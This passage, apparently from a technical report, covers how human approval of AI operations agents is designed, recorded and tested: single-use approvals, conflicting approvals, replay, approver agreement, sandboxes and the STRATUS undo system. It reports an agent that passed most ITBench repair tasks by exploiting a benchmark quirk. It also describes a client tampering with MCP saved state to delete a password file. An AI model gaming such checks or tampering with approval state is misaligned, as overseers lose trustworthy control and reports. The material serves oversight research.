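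It also doesn't recognize two approvals for the same fix as duplicates, because each has its own allowance. LegalZoom's incident agent had a similar problem. Restarts and repeated triggers made it investigate the same incident more than once, so it posted several conflicting conclusions and opened duplicate code changes. LegalZoom now has the agent search for earlier work before starting.

### Verifying and recording the result

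A deployment service at MewDesign once accepted a request before the running software had changed. So Pang and colleagues now require evidence from the running system, such as its version and health. For checkout, this would mean confirming that the servers run version 41 and that test payments go through.

Verification should also check for changes that nobody approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes listing the objects that may change, the permitted changes and everything that must stay the same. Software would then compare this list with what it observes after the action. This check could catch a rollback that restored version 41 but also reset the payment settings.

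Elastic recommends recording the evidence the workflow collected, what the approver submitted, which branch ran, and what the action and its verification returned. The record should also include refused and expired proposals, because the approval rates needed for inverse weighting can't be calculated without them. These should have separate labels, because a refusal reflects someone's judgment, while an expired request may only mean that the approver was unavailable.

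### Two safe approvals, one outage

He and Yu leave one case unsolved. A service runs on three servers and needs at least two. One agent has approval to drain the first server, and another has approval to drain the second. Each approval was reasonable when it was given, but if both agents act, the service is left with one server. Checking that each approval is genuine and used only once wouldn't prevent this. A version check might not either, because draining the first server doesn't necessarily change the second server's version.

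A related problem is what database engineers call write skew. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026) describes two infrastructure operations, each of which first checks that the other hasn't happened. If they run one after the other, the second finds the first one's change and stops, but if both check before either writes, both go ahead. A solution should meet the standard in *CoAgent* (2026), which is that two agents repairing separate faults in a cluster should leave it as if a single operator had repaired them in sequence.

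One solution is to invalidate every pending approval whenever anything changes. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), several validators vote on each infrastructure change. If they review two proposals in parallel, only the first can run, and the second needs a new review. This is slow on a busy system, so the design tracks changes separately for each part of the infrastructure, such as one database cluster. A change to one part then doesn't invalidate approvals for another, but the design would presumably miss a conflict between two clusters that back each other up.

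He and Yu suggest shared reservations instead. The first drain would reserve the service's one spare server, and the second would have to wait until it was free again. The target would also need to check, at the moment of the change, that two servers would remain. KedgeFlow's prototype has neither the reservations nor this check, so for now a team using such a design needs another way to make sure its approvers know about each other's decisions.

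### What people are asked to approve

The approvals described so far each cover one exact change, but many systems request approval for something larger. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviews 21 production agent systems, many of them coding assistants, and finds that 15 request approval while the agent is working. Most of these request it for single commands or calls. Others request it for a tool, a batch of related actions, a plan, a set of file changes or an expansion of the agent's permissions.

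An approval step could also allow a bounded campaign, in which one approval covers a series of similar changes within fixed limits. The closest types in the review are batches and permissions that last for a session.

| What the person approves | Checkout example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single command | Install version 41 on server 7 | The approver can see the exact change | Many prompts, with little sign of how the commands fit together |
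| Tool | Let the agent use the rollback tool | Few prompts if the permission lasts | May cover targets that the approver never considered |
| Plan | Pause deployments, roll back checkout, test payments, resume deployments | Shows the purpose and order of the steps | The commands may differ from the plan |
| Bounded campaign | Roll back up to 20 checkout servers, one at a time, before 4 pm, and stop if errors rise | One decision covers repetitive work | Depends on software that enforces every limit |

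People quickly tire of approving every command. Wang and colleagues note that a single coding task can trigger dozens of prompts, and that people respond by clicking without reading. The most common remedy is an "always allow" button, which permanently permits actions of the same kind. Each click widens what the agent can do without asking, and few systems make it easy to undo this. Another remedy is to ask only when an action would leave a sandbox. Anthropic reports that this cut prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, by 84%, but it helps little with production changes, which by definition take place outside a sandbox.

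Plans and file comparisons give approvers the most information, but they are rare. The typical prompt shows one raw command and doesn't explain the risk. Approval of a plan is also harder to tie to exact actions. If the second step is "roll back checkout", the approver may not have seen the version number, and the first step may change the conditions that made the second one safe. It seems sensible to treat approval of a plan as approval of its purpose, and to freeze and check each command separately before it runs. For a campaign over a fixed set of servers, a team could issue one single-use allowance per server, so that approval for twenty rollbacks can't be used to run a twenty-first.

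Some systems let the approver edit an action as well as accept or refuse it. An edited action is a new proposal, so it needs its own dry run, and if it succeeds, the approver deserves part of the credit.

### Pausing, resuming and running out of time

Software has to save the agent's unfinished work while a person decides. *Agent-First Tool API* stores a snapshot of the pending call, including its parameters and the risk assessment, and lets the agent do other things in the meantime. After approval, it restores the snapshot and continues with the same parameters.

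In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, a server that needs an answer ends the call and returns a question, optionally with a block of saved state (Model Context Protocol, *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, 2026). The client, the program that runs the agent, asks the user and then repeats the original call with the answer and any saved state. No server has to stay connected during the wait, and a different copy of the server can finish the job.

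The saved state passes through the client, which could alter it. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a tool that asks for confirmation before it deletes three files. A malicious client changes the saved state from step one to step two and replaces the three files with the system's password file. The server then continues as though the user had agreed. MCP therefore requires servers to detect tampering whenever the state affects what the caller may do. It also recommends tying the state to the user and the original request, and giving it a short expiry.

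These measures don't stop a client from submitting the same valid state twice, so if an action must not happen more than once, the server needs its own record of used approvals. Liu's prototype marks an approval as used before it acts. It also rechecks permissions, so revoking a permission during the wait takes effect. But it keeps its records in one process's memory, so they wouldn't survive a crash.

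Even a perfect snapshot preserves only the proposal, and the system it concerns may change before the agent resumes. When one of MewDesign's agents resumes, it works out the system's current state from up-to-date records and looks for signs that the action has already happened. Pang and colleagues have not yet tested how well this works after a real interruption.

By default, Elastic's approval step waits indefinitely for a response, so teams have to set their own time limit. The guide suggests minutes for a traffic shift during an outage and perhaps hours for planned maintenance. It says silence must never count as approval. It also recommends listing pending requests with their age, severity and target, because a few forgotten requests can easily become a backlog.

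Letting a request expire prevents an unapproved action but leaves the problem unfixed. In Microsoft's example of a memory alarm at 3:47 a.m., if the engineer didn't wake up, a 30-minute limit would cancel the proposed restart at about 4:15, and the service would still be running out of memory. LegalZoom decided against approvals for its incident agent because it couldn't count on a request reaching someone at the right moment. When that agent works on its own, it has read-only access by default. It can investigate and open draft code changes, but people make the repairs.

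Other teams could page a second approver or approve a narrow set of reversible actions in advance. Elastic recommends measuring how long requests wait and whether people respond before the evidence is out of date. If most requests expire unanswered, the agent is effectively in observe-only mode, whichever mode its owners selected.

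## Keeping an experiment repeatable when a person approves actions

An approved rollback depends on a model, a live system and a person, so no second run will match the first in every detail. Another team can check the result by exact replay or by repeating the protocol. In an exact replay, software feeds in the stored proposals, tool responses and approvals and checks that everything computed from them comes out the same. To repeat the protocol, the team starts new runs under the same rules and expects events to occur at similar rates.

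A replay can uncover a bug in the approval software or a miscounted success, but it can't show whether the agent would propose the same rollback again, because the proposal is one of the replay's inputs. *PACE* (2026), which describes a security system for agents, therefore reports live reruns separately, as replications that need not match. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents' runs, treats rerunning a prompt on a hosted model a month later as a new experiment, because hosted models change.

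Exact replay can fail even when no model is involved. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded code, unchanged, from 71 failed runs on a benchmark of simulated apps. Under the declared settings, only 42 runs matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random number generator before every step, 68 matched. Most of the original mismatches were trivial. In 25 runs, the code printed a different expiry time for a login token, and at least 24 of those runs made the same database changes as before. But in four others, the printed output and test results matched while the database changes did not. A team should therefore state in advance what has to match.

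Fresh runs can also reach the same decision through different steps. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) gave an agent 50 data problems three times each, using an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. The agent made the same final decision all three times in 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, all three runs ended with the decision to quarantine a record, but only the first called the tool for escalating to a person. In an approval experiment, that difference could determine whether anyone reviews the case.

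How often runs agree also depends on how many are compared, even when the agent is the same. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, all three runs will agree in 73% of cases (0.9³ + 0.1³), but all eight runs will agree in only 43%. Success rates also vary by chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran identical setups ten times and concluded that a gain of three percentage points on a single run could be noise.

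### Four sources of variation

Two runs of an approval experiment can differ in the model's output, the state of the system, the approver's decision and the delay before that decision. A team can fix, record or randomize each of these.

| What varies | Fix it | Record it | Randomize it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | Replay stored outputs | Save every output with the model version and settings | Run the agent several times on each incident |
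| System state | Restore the same snapshot of a test copy | Log versions, traffic and other changes under way | Assign live incidents to modes by a random draw |
| Approver's decision | Use a script or a recorded decision | Log who decided, what evidence they saw and why | Draw the approver from those on call |
| Delay | Use a set wait on a simulated clock | Timestamp each stage | Draw waits from a log of real ones |

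A hosted model's output still varies at a temperature of zero, the setting many teams use to make it repeatable. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that the output varies because the provider processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch slightly changes the arithmetic. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed replayed exactly. For hosted models, the paper reports how often the replayed action matched the original instead of claiming that it always does.

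Delay is easier to control in a test. *ContractBench* (2026) runs agents on a simulated clock, with fixed seeds and model versions. Of 733 combinations of model and task, 86.6% gave the same result in all three runs. Most of the rest involved tasks that depend on timing. Approval experiments may have the same problem, because every run includes a wait of uncertain length.

Varying one thing at a time helps separate the sources of noise. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reran whole agents three times and separately had a model grade the same saved runs three times. Each source of noise had a standard deviation of about one percentage point. A team could measure variation between approvers the same way, by sending the same saved proposals to several people.

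### The run manifest

A run manifest is a file, written before the first run, that contains what a second team would need to repeat the experiment. For the checkout agent it might look like this:

| Field | Checkout example |
|---|---|
| Model and prompts | Exact model version, its settings and the full text of every prompt |
| Tools | Version and input format of the log search and rollback tools |
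| Permissions | May read everything and roll back checkout; may not touch the database |
| Approval policy | One on-call engineer decides under written criteria, sees the dry run, and has 30 minutes |
| Starting state | Version 42 on 20 servers, with a snapshot for test copies |
| Assignment | A stored random list that gives each new incident its execution mode |
| Stopping rule | 300 incidents, or the first outage that the agent causes |

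Recording the model's name isn't enough to make an experiment repeatable. Zhao and colleagues warn that an agent's tools can change while its model and benchmark keep the same names, and they recommend saving the documents it can consult as well. Researchers also need to check the recorded settings against the requests the software sent. Khatchadourian's logs recorded a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, but the requests omitted the setting, so the models ran at the provider's default.

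A stopping rule prevents a team from ending the experiment when the results happen to look good. A team that checks the results every week and stops as soon as approval seems to help will too often find a benefit that doesn't exist.

Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond End-to-End Success* how software can enforce a manifest. Before testing agents on simulated hacking tasks, they fixed the order of all the runs and stored a digest (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes) of each important input. After a review, a separate approval file tied the manifest to one version of the source code, and the software would not run anything that no longer matched. A digest shows only that a file has changed, so a team needs to keep the files themselves to find out what changed.

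The study also shows why it helps to record the exact model version. One experiment tested whether a hint about which services used which protocol would help Gemini 2.5 Flash find a piece of information it needed. The model found it in 95.4% of runs with the hint and 65.5% of runs with a neutral message of the same length. Shao and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.7 Flash, keeping the tasks, messages and run order the same, and the hint had the opposite effect. If the notes had said only "Gemini Flash", this would have looked like a failed replication.

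### Interrupted runs

The manifest describes the plan, while what actually happened goes in an append-only record. Software adds an entry when a run starts, waits for approval, resumes, fails or finishes, and never edits or deletes earlier entries. A retry gets its own entry, and the entry for the earlier attempt is kept.

Without such a record, a team can easily bias its results by rerunning whatever crashed. Suppose that of 100 runs, 60 succeed, 20 fail and 20 crash because the agent got lost in a long investigation. If the team restarts the crashed runs until they finish, about three quarters of them will eventually succeed, and the success rate will rise from 60% to 75% even though the agent hasn't improved.

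In the Gemini 2.5 Flash experiment, a fault in the testing software ended 7 of 276 runs early. Five were in the group that got the neutral message, two were in a group that got no message, and none were in the group that got the hint. Shao and colleagues kept all seven in the record and did not rerun them. They excluded the affected pairs from the main comparison and calculated how much the missing results could have changed it. Even if all five lost runs with the neutral message had succeeded, the hint group would still have led by about 28 points.

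Waiting for a person is part of approval-required mode, so a run that ends because no approver answered overnight is a valid result, and the team shouldn't restart it in the morning.

### Where the approvals come from

Only an experiment with live approvers can measure human judgment directly. Written criteria, such as approving an action only if its dry run touches nothing besides checkout, make their decisions more repeatable. But people still interpret criteria differently, and they get tired. A second experiment can reuse the criteria, but approvers have to make the decisions again.

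Using a fixed script to answer approval requests treats every run the same. For *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built software that lets agents operate physics instruments. In a real laboratory, a person has to approve each change to an instrument. Their benchmark used simulated instruments, and the software automatically granted every request in all 1,850 runs. That was reasonable for comparing agents, but the scores don't measure how the agents would do with a person who sometimes refuses.

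A script can also refuse actions. Liu tested two setups that were identical except that one approved every action with an effect and the other declined them all. Running both shows what an agent does at each extreme, and a script with rules can imitate a policy in between. Scripts still leave out human judgment, and they leave out human delay unless someone adds a realistic wait.

An experiment can reuse real human judgments by recording each decision and having software look it up when the agent makes the same proposal again. Two proposals should count as the same only if the operation, target, parameters, system version and evidence all match, since a difference in any of them could change the decision. The record won't cover every proposal, because an agent that takes a different route will sooner or later propose something that nobody has judged.

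Khatchadourian points out that a replay needs an explicit rule for such requests. The best rule for approvals is probably to pause the run and send the new proposal to a person who works from the original criteria and doesn't know how other runs turned out. That decision is then added to the record and marked as new. If nobody is available, the run should end as "unjudged". Reusing the decision on the most similar proposal would be a mistake, because "roll back to version 40" differs from "roll back to version 41" by only one digit, yet version 40 may not work with the database.

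The results should also include proposals that nobody judged. Suppose a rerun produces 100 proposals, of which 70 match proposals recorded in the original experiment, and approvers had accepted 60 of those 70. The approval rate is between 60% and 90%, depending on how approvers would have judged the other 30. Dropping those 30 would give a rate of 86%, but it would apply only to proposals that match the recorded ones.

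The remaining option is to have a model stand in for the approver. It can answer any proposal at any hour, but it may not answer as people do. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had 19 people work with an agent that made plans such as delivery routes. Each person knew facts missing from the agent's records, answered its questions, and accepted or rejected its plans. After a wrong plan, people left out the fact that would have corrected it in 43% of their replies, while a model with a simple prompt left it out in only 7%. The agent's job is therefore easier with the model than with people, because a refusal that includes the missing fact tells the agent how to fix its plan.

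Tang and colleagues then used the 79 recorded sessions to calibrate a better stand-in, which withheld the fact in 48% of replies. Averaged over 11 measures of how people reply, it was about half as far from people as the simple model was. However, the participants had software that checked each plan for them. The study therefore suggests that a model can imitate how people refuse a plan they know is wrong. It doesn't test whether a model overlooks the same faults as people, which is arguably more important for an approver.

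Agreement with people isn't enough to validate a stand-in approver either. *GAUGE* (2026) cautions that a model's ratings can closely follow human satisfaction even when satisfaction has little to do with whether the agent succeeded. A team should compare the stand-in's decisions both with human decisions and with what the changes would have done.

| Source of approvals | What it keeps | What it loses |
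|---|---|---|
| Live people with written criteria | Human judgment and real delays | The same decisions on a rerun |
| Fixed script | Identical treatment of every run | Judgment, and usually delay |
| Recorded decisions | Human judgment of exact proposals | Proposals outside the record |
| Model as approver | An answer to every proposal, cheaply | Assurance that it makes the mistakes people make |

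### One approval for a whole campaign

A bounded campaign can also reduce variation. A person approves fixed criteria once, and software checks each later action against them. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues tried this in a self-driving laboratory, where software plans experiments and runs instruments (*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, 2026). Their agent had to find the best conditions for making a dye. A plate held 28 small samples, called wells, and the agent chose which one an instrument should measure next.

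A researcher approved the objective, the metric, the measurement method, the volume per injection, a budget of 20 injections and the list of permitted wells. Each time the agent submitted a well, software checked that the well was on the list and not already waiting, that the method was the approved one, and that the budget wasn't used up. The researcher could stop the agent at any time. During one period of almost eight and a half hours, the researcher sent no messages and the agent submitted 13 wells, each of which would have had to wait for a person if every submission had needed separate approval.

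In 465 tool calls, the software refused or deferred 12 requests. Most involved coordination problems, such as a well already in the queue or an instrument another session was using. None of the 12 involved an unapproved method or an overspent budget, so the live campaign provides little evidence of how well those two limits hold.

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the budget from 20 injections to 30. The approval interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was made directly in the database. The agent used only 20 injections within the campaign, but the budget can matter even if the agent doesn't use all of it.

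Liu and colleagues ran 23 more campaigns on the stored measurements, with budgets from 1 to 28 injections. The agent typically reached the best well at around its seventh injection. In the single campaign with 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it went through the wells in order and reached the best one on its 21st. One run is weak evidence, but it suggests that the approved limits influence an agent's choices as well as restricting them. An amended limit should therefore count as a new approval, with its own version in the manifest.

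These reruns were possible because the laboratory had tried to measure all 28 wells, so the simulator had a stored file for whatever the agent picked. An operations agent has far more possible actions, and a log of past approvals will cover few of them. Campaign approval partly avoids this problem, since a second team can reuse the criteria word for word and apply them to new actions. But nobody judges those actions individually, and twenty injections under one approval provide evidence about only one human decision.

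### How far two approvers agree

If the result depends on who was on call, another team is unlikely to reproduce it. To measure this, a team can give two approvers the same frozen proposals and have them decide independently. Suppose they judge 100:

| | B accepts | B refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 80 | 6 | 86 |
| A refuses | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

They agree on 88 proposals, which sounds high. But two people who each accepted 86% at random, without reading anything, would also agree often. Both would accept 0.86 × 0.86 = 74% of proposals and both would refuse 0.14 × 0.14 = 2%, for a total of about 76%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the approvers achieved:

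κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.88 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These approvers scored about halfway between the two. They agreed poorly on refusals: each refused 14 proposals, but only 8 of those were the same. Their approval rates are identical, so a dashboard would show no difference between them, yet replacing A with B would change the decision on 12 proposals.

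For comparison, *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 between a model that graded agents' work and a human rater. But it counted ambiguous cases as agreement, which raises the kappas. An approval experiment shouldn't do this, because approvers matter most when proposals are ambiguous.

Kappa becomes misleading when refusals are very rare. If two approvers both accept 98 of 100 proposals and each refuses a different one of the other two, they agree 98% of the time, but kappa is slightly below zero. *Sentipolis* (2026), a study of simulated societies, called its agreement coefficients uninformative for a kind of violation that hardly ever occurred. Publishing the full table of both approvers' decisions along with kappa is safer, as is including enough doubtful proposals in the test to produce some refusals.

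If the two approvers often disagree in a pilot, the team can discuss the disputed proposals and rewrite the criteria, but it should settle the criteria before the experiment begins and not change them afterward. Even when the approvers agree, their decisions may be wrong, since both may miss the same fault.

### A three-arm protocol

Suppose the checkout team wants to know whether its agent helps, and how much the approver adds. It plans for 300 incidents, 100 in each of three groups, or arms. A stored random list assigns each incident to an arm when the alarm goes off, before anyone has looked at the incident. Alarms from the same outage share one assignment because they aren't independent.

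In the observe-only arm, engineers handle the incident as usual, and the agent records its proposal where they can't see it. In the approval-required arm, the agent sends its proposal to an on-call engineer, who has 30 minutes to decide using the written criteria. If the engineer refuses or the request expires, people take over. In the automatic arm, people handle the live incident while the agent acts without approval in a sandbox. The sandbox is an isolated test copy where the team has reproduced the fault.

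For every request, software logs when the proposal was ready, when the approver received it, opened it and decided, when the change finished, and when checkout recovered. The time between receiving and opening a request shows whether the approver was available, and the time between opening and deciding shows how long the review took. An expired request has no decision time, but its wait was at least 30 minutes. Leaving these requests out would make approval look faster than it is. As long as fewer than half expire, the team can report the median wait over all requests.

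The main comparison is between the observe-only and approval-required arms, and every incident counts in the arm to which the list assigned it. Medical researchers call this intention-to-treat analysis. Suppose the agent makes one proposal for each of the 100 incidents in the approval arm, and the team counts how often checkout recovers within an hour:

| What happened to the proposal | Incidents | Recovered within an hour |
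|---|---|---|
| Approved | 65 | 52 (80%) |
| Refused | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Expired | 15 | 3 (20%) |
| Whole approval-required arm | 100 | 63 (63%) |
| Whole observe-only arm | 100 | 60 (60%) |

If the team looked only at approved proposals, it would report 80% against 60%, but much of that gap could come from which proposals the approver chose. When the team compares all incidents by assigned arm, the difference is three points, with a 95% interval from about 10 points worse to 16 points better. Incidents also stay in their assigned arm when the agent proposes nothing or an engineer fixes the problem before the request expires.

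The team should analyze the sandbox results separately, because a test copy may recover more easily than the live service. To check this, the team can also run the 65 approved changes in the sandbox and see how often they end as they did in production. If the outcomes match well, the automatic arm gives a reasonable idea of what the agent would do without an approver. Incidents that the team can't reproduce stay in the arm as missing results, and the team should report how much these missing results could change the success rate.

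The team can also use the sandbox to separate the effect of waiting from the effect of the approver's judgment. They run each proposal twice from the same snapshot, once immediately and once after a delay drawn from the approval arm's log. Because no one reviews the proposal either time, any consistent difference between the runs is due to the delay.

A hundred incidents per arm would usually be enough to detect a 20-percentage-point difference in recovery rates. For an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference, the team would need about 4,100 per arm. Comparing recovery times instead of counting recoveries within an hour might reduce that number, but a team with a few incidents a week would probably detect only large effects.

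## Tests without live changes: replay, sandboxes and read-only operation

Few teams have thousands of live incidents to use in an experiment, and an agent's mistakes on a live system could harm customers. Testing therefore usually starts where the agent can't break anything people use. A team can have the agent investigate recordings of old incidents, repair faults deliberately introduced into a test copy of the system, or watch live incidents without acting.

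### Replay of past incidents

In one kind of replay, the agent gets the stored logs, measurements and request traces from an old incident and has to work out the cause afresh. Every agent gets the same evidence, and a team can run hundreds of cases overnight. An exact replay instead reuses the agent's old answers to check a team's calculations.

Deciding what counts as a correct answer is harder. Most collections of past failures record only which component was at fault. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *OpenRCA 2.0* that this makes the task too easy, because an agent can match a pattern and name the right service without knowing how the fault produced the symptoms. Their 500 cases also record the path from cause to symptom. They broke each system on purpose so that they could trace the effects forward from a known fault, which is more reliable than guessing backward from the symptoms.

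Averaged over 11 models, agents found the exact set of causes in only 20.7% of cases. They named at least one faulty service in 76.0%, and in 61.5% they also connected it to the symptom by a verified path. So nearly a fifth of the answers that named a faulty service had no valid account of how the fault spread. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) reports a similar gap, using paths that people annotated by hand.

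If an agent only gives advice, naming the faulty service may be enough, since it tells the engineer where to look. An agent that acts needs a more complete diagnosis. If it knows only that checkout is at fault, it could restart the service, add servers or roll back, but only the rollback removes the memory leak. If two services are faulty and the agent finds only one, its fix may work as intended and customers may still notice no improvement.

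The cases in OpenRCA 2.0 are recordings of injected faults in demonstration software, whereas the original *OpenRCA* used 335 failures from three enterprise systems. The dataset card *OpenRCA2 v1* (2026) describes the selection of a 500-case version, in which 314 cases come from a single train-ticket application. The selection dropped any case whose causal graph contained a loop. That rule would probably exclude the checkout incident, where slow payments trigger retries and the retries slow payments further.

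The choice of cases can determine which method looks best. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) warns that oversimplified cases may inflate scores. For example, a method can succeed just by picking the service with the strongest symptoms if that service is also the broken one. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, point out that a lead in a score pooled over several applications doesn't show which applications it holds for. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), general-purpose agents with simple tools beat agents designed specially for diagnosis. It seems sensible to include both a simple agent and a simple statistical method for comparison in any replay test, because a specialized agent's high score may only mean that the cases were easy.

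### Hindsight and missing cases

Replaying real incidents gives a more realistic mix of faults, but the recordings contain hindsight. By the time anyone assembles them, people have decided that there was an incident, when it began and which data to keep. Someone may have renamed the ticket "checkout memory leak after version 42". A team can remove some of this hindsight by deleting everything recorded after the alarm and restoring the ticket's original text, but it can't add data that nobody collected. Zhao and colleagues report that when Microsoft tested its diagnostic agent FLASH on 250 production incidents, the agent's tools returned prepared outputs. In such a test, an agent that makes a useful query nobody made at the time may get no answer.

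Other incidents are missing altogether. Zhao and colleagues note that production datasets overrepresent incidents that someone detected and documented. If an engineer restarts a server, sees the problem disappear and writes nothing down, no replay will include that incident. Suppose a team has records for 60 of its last 100 incidents, and the agent solves 48 of those 60 in replay. The replay score is 80%, but the rate over all 100 could be anything from 48% to 88%, depending on how many of the 40 unrecorded incidents the agent would have solved.

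Google replays recent incidents every night. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe three grades of reference answer for scoring agents. Bronze answers are software guesses, Gold answers are verified by experts, and Silver answers come from programs that Google calibrates against Gold. Errors in the reference answers limit the score. If one Bronze answer in ten is wrong, an agent that is always right will score only 90%. Google therefore keeps sending a varied sample of incidents to experts for checking.

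A model grades how the agent investigated, while fixed rules grade the fix it chose. The fix counts as correct only if it matches the Gold answer exactly, including the program and version. For example, "roll back" gets no credit, but "roll checkout back to version 41" might. The set of incidents keeps shifting to more recent ones, which presumably also reduces the chance that a model saw them in training.

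Google collects Gold answers by having its software suggest what fixed an incident as soon as the on-call engineer declares it over. The engineer then accepts, edits or rejects the suggestion. This saves work, but a tired engineer could accept a plausible wrong answer. Requiring an exact match can also penalize a good agent. If the engineer rolled back checkout and the agent would have switched off the feature that leaked memory, the agent gets no credit, though its fix might have been quicker.

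Papapanagiotou and colleagues say an agent must succeed often enough against Gold answers before Google lets it act without approval in a given kind of situation. They don't publish scores from the nightly tests.

### Sandboxes with injected faults

In a sandbox, the agent can act and researchers can see what happens. AIOpsLab, a widely used benchmark, runs demonstration applications on Kubernetes, introduces a fault, and gives the agent tools to investigate and repair it. *AOI* (2026) counts 86 tasks in the benchmark: 32 require the agent only to detect whether there is a fault, 28 to locate it, 13 to identify its cause, and 13 to repair it. The paper lists 49 (57%) as solved by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model that newer ones would probably beat.

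AIOpsLab's overall score is a poor guide to whether an agent can safely make changes, because an agent could score 85% without solving any of the repair tasks. The criterion for a repair is also lenient. According to *Incident-Arena* (2026), a repair passes if every service is up afterwards, so a restart that hid the checkout leak for an hour could pass. *Incident-Arena* uses software that businesses run, including the online-shop program Saleor, along with an imitation of the team's Slack chat.

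ITBench covers a wider range of work, including repairing services, controlling cloud costs and checking compliance. Its own agent, running on GPT-4o, solved 9.2% of the repair problems in 2025. That model dates from 2024, so the score is weak evidence of what agents can do now.

ORCA-bench tests diagnosis rather than repair. It has 1,079 on-call tasks on a running system, where agents can read telemetry and source code. Zhao and colleagues report that agents named causes that didn't exist in up to 40% of cases. They also report that access to the source code changed every measure of performance, so a team that tests an agent with the code and deploys it without shouldn't expect the same results.

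Injected faults tend to be simpler than natural ones, usually with one thing breaking at a known moment inside the system under test. Zhao and colleagues note that this leaves out faults that develop gradually, several faults at once, faults caused by policies, and faults at outside suppliers. Agents may also learn patterns specific to a benchmark, such as that something in the application is always broken.

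### How STRATUS undoes its mistakes

Sandboxes are most useful for testing what an agent does after a repair fails. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tries a repair, measures whether things got worse, and undoes it if they did. Two of the system's four agents detect and diagnose problems and have read-only access. A third makes repairs, and a fourth undoes them.

STRATUS measures how bad things are with a severity score:

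μ = w₁ × (active alerts) + w₂ × (broken service agreements) + w₃ × (unhealthy servers)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a complete outage counts as infinitely severe. Before a repair, the system records its current state and severity. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands. If the severity has not increased, the repair stays. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state, and the repair agent can try a different repair, up to nine more times.

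In one example from the paper, the agent moves work off a faulty server. Severity rises from 12 to 18 during the move and then falls to 9, so the change stays. In another, the agent shuts a service down, installs a bad version and starts it again. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

Chen and colleagues call the resulting guarantee transactional no-regression. Whenever no repair is under way, the severity is no higher than when STRATUS first detected the failure. This follows because reading doesn't change the severity, STRATUS keeps only repairs that don't raise it, and undoing a repair returns it to its level before the repair.

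This assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that each repair has a limited number of commands, and that undoing restores the earlier state exactly. To make exact undo plausible, STRATUS refuses actions it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. It keeps a stack of changes, each with the state of the affected resource, and reverses the newest first.

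Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult, especially for application data and anything that reaches outside systems. A rollback can restore checkout's version but can't take back a confirmation email. Recovery is also a separate skill from doing the task. *UndoBench* (2026) ran agents on the same tasks with and without an injected fault. On tasks they completed without the fault, agents recovered from it in only 46.7% of runs (1,124 of 2,406). That rate doesn't apply directly to STRATUS's undo agent, which works through its stack mechanically, but the result is a reason to test undo separately from repair.

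The guarantee also protects customers less than it may seem to, because it covers only the state before and after a repair, and customers use the service in between. In the bad-version example, they would experience the rise to 30 even though the record shows 15 before and after. A repair that corrupts orders without setting off an alert doesn't raise the severity at all.

The proof also assumes that nothing else changes the system. On a live service, traffic rises and falls, engineers deploy new versions, and other software adds servers. STRATUS might therefore keep a harmful repair because a drop in traffic lowered severity, or undo a good one because a rise in traffic increased it.

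On AIOpsLab's 13 repair problems, STRATUS with GPT-4o solved nine, while the benchmark's own agent solved six. With so few problems, a lead of three could easily be chance. A more informative comparison is between versions of STRATUS itself:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 (15%) | 73 seconds |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 (23%) | 1,222 seconds |
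| Retries with undo | 9 of 13 (69%) | 812 seconds |

Retrying helped little unless STRATUS first undid the failed attempt, presumably because each bad repair left a harder problem for the next. The 69% also means that most successes came after at least one failure. A failed attempt in a sandbox takes a minute or two of computing, but in production customers would be using the service during each one, so the number of failed attempts deserves as much attention as the final score.

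On ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 repair problems. In eight of these, it relied on a quirk of the benchmark. The software that injected the fault lost track of a program once it restarted, so restarting the failing programs one by one made the fault disappear. Chen and colleagues say this may not work on real faults that persist, such as a wrong setting or broken hardware. Perhaps only one of the nine successes shows that STRATUS can do more than restart programs. The team could see this only because they inspected what the agent did in each run, not just the overall score.

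### Read-only operation on live incidents

An agent in observe-only mode analyzes real faults as they develop, while the evidence is still incomplete. Engineers often call this shadow mode, particularly when staff can't see the agent's output. To score the agent, a team saves each recommendation with a timestamp and later compares it with what people did.

The details of the comparison matter. Suppose the engineer rolls checkout back to version 41 at 3:10 pm and payments recover:

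| Agent's record | Score | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back to 41, at 3:05 | Match | Whether acting five minutes earlier would have helped |
| Roll back to 41, at 3:20 | Late match | Whether the agent had seen the engineer's rollback in the logs |
| Restart checkout, at 3:05 | Disagreement | How long the restart would have helped |
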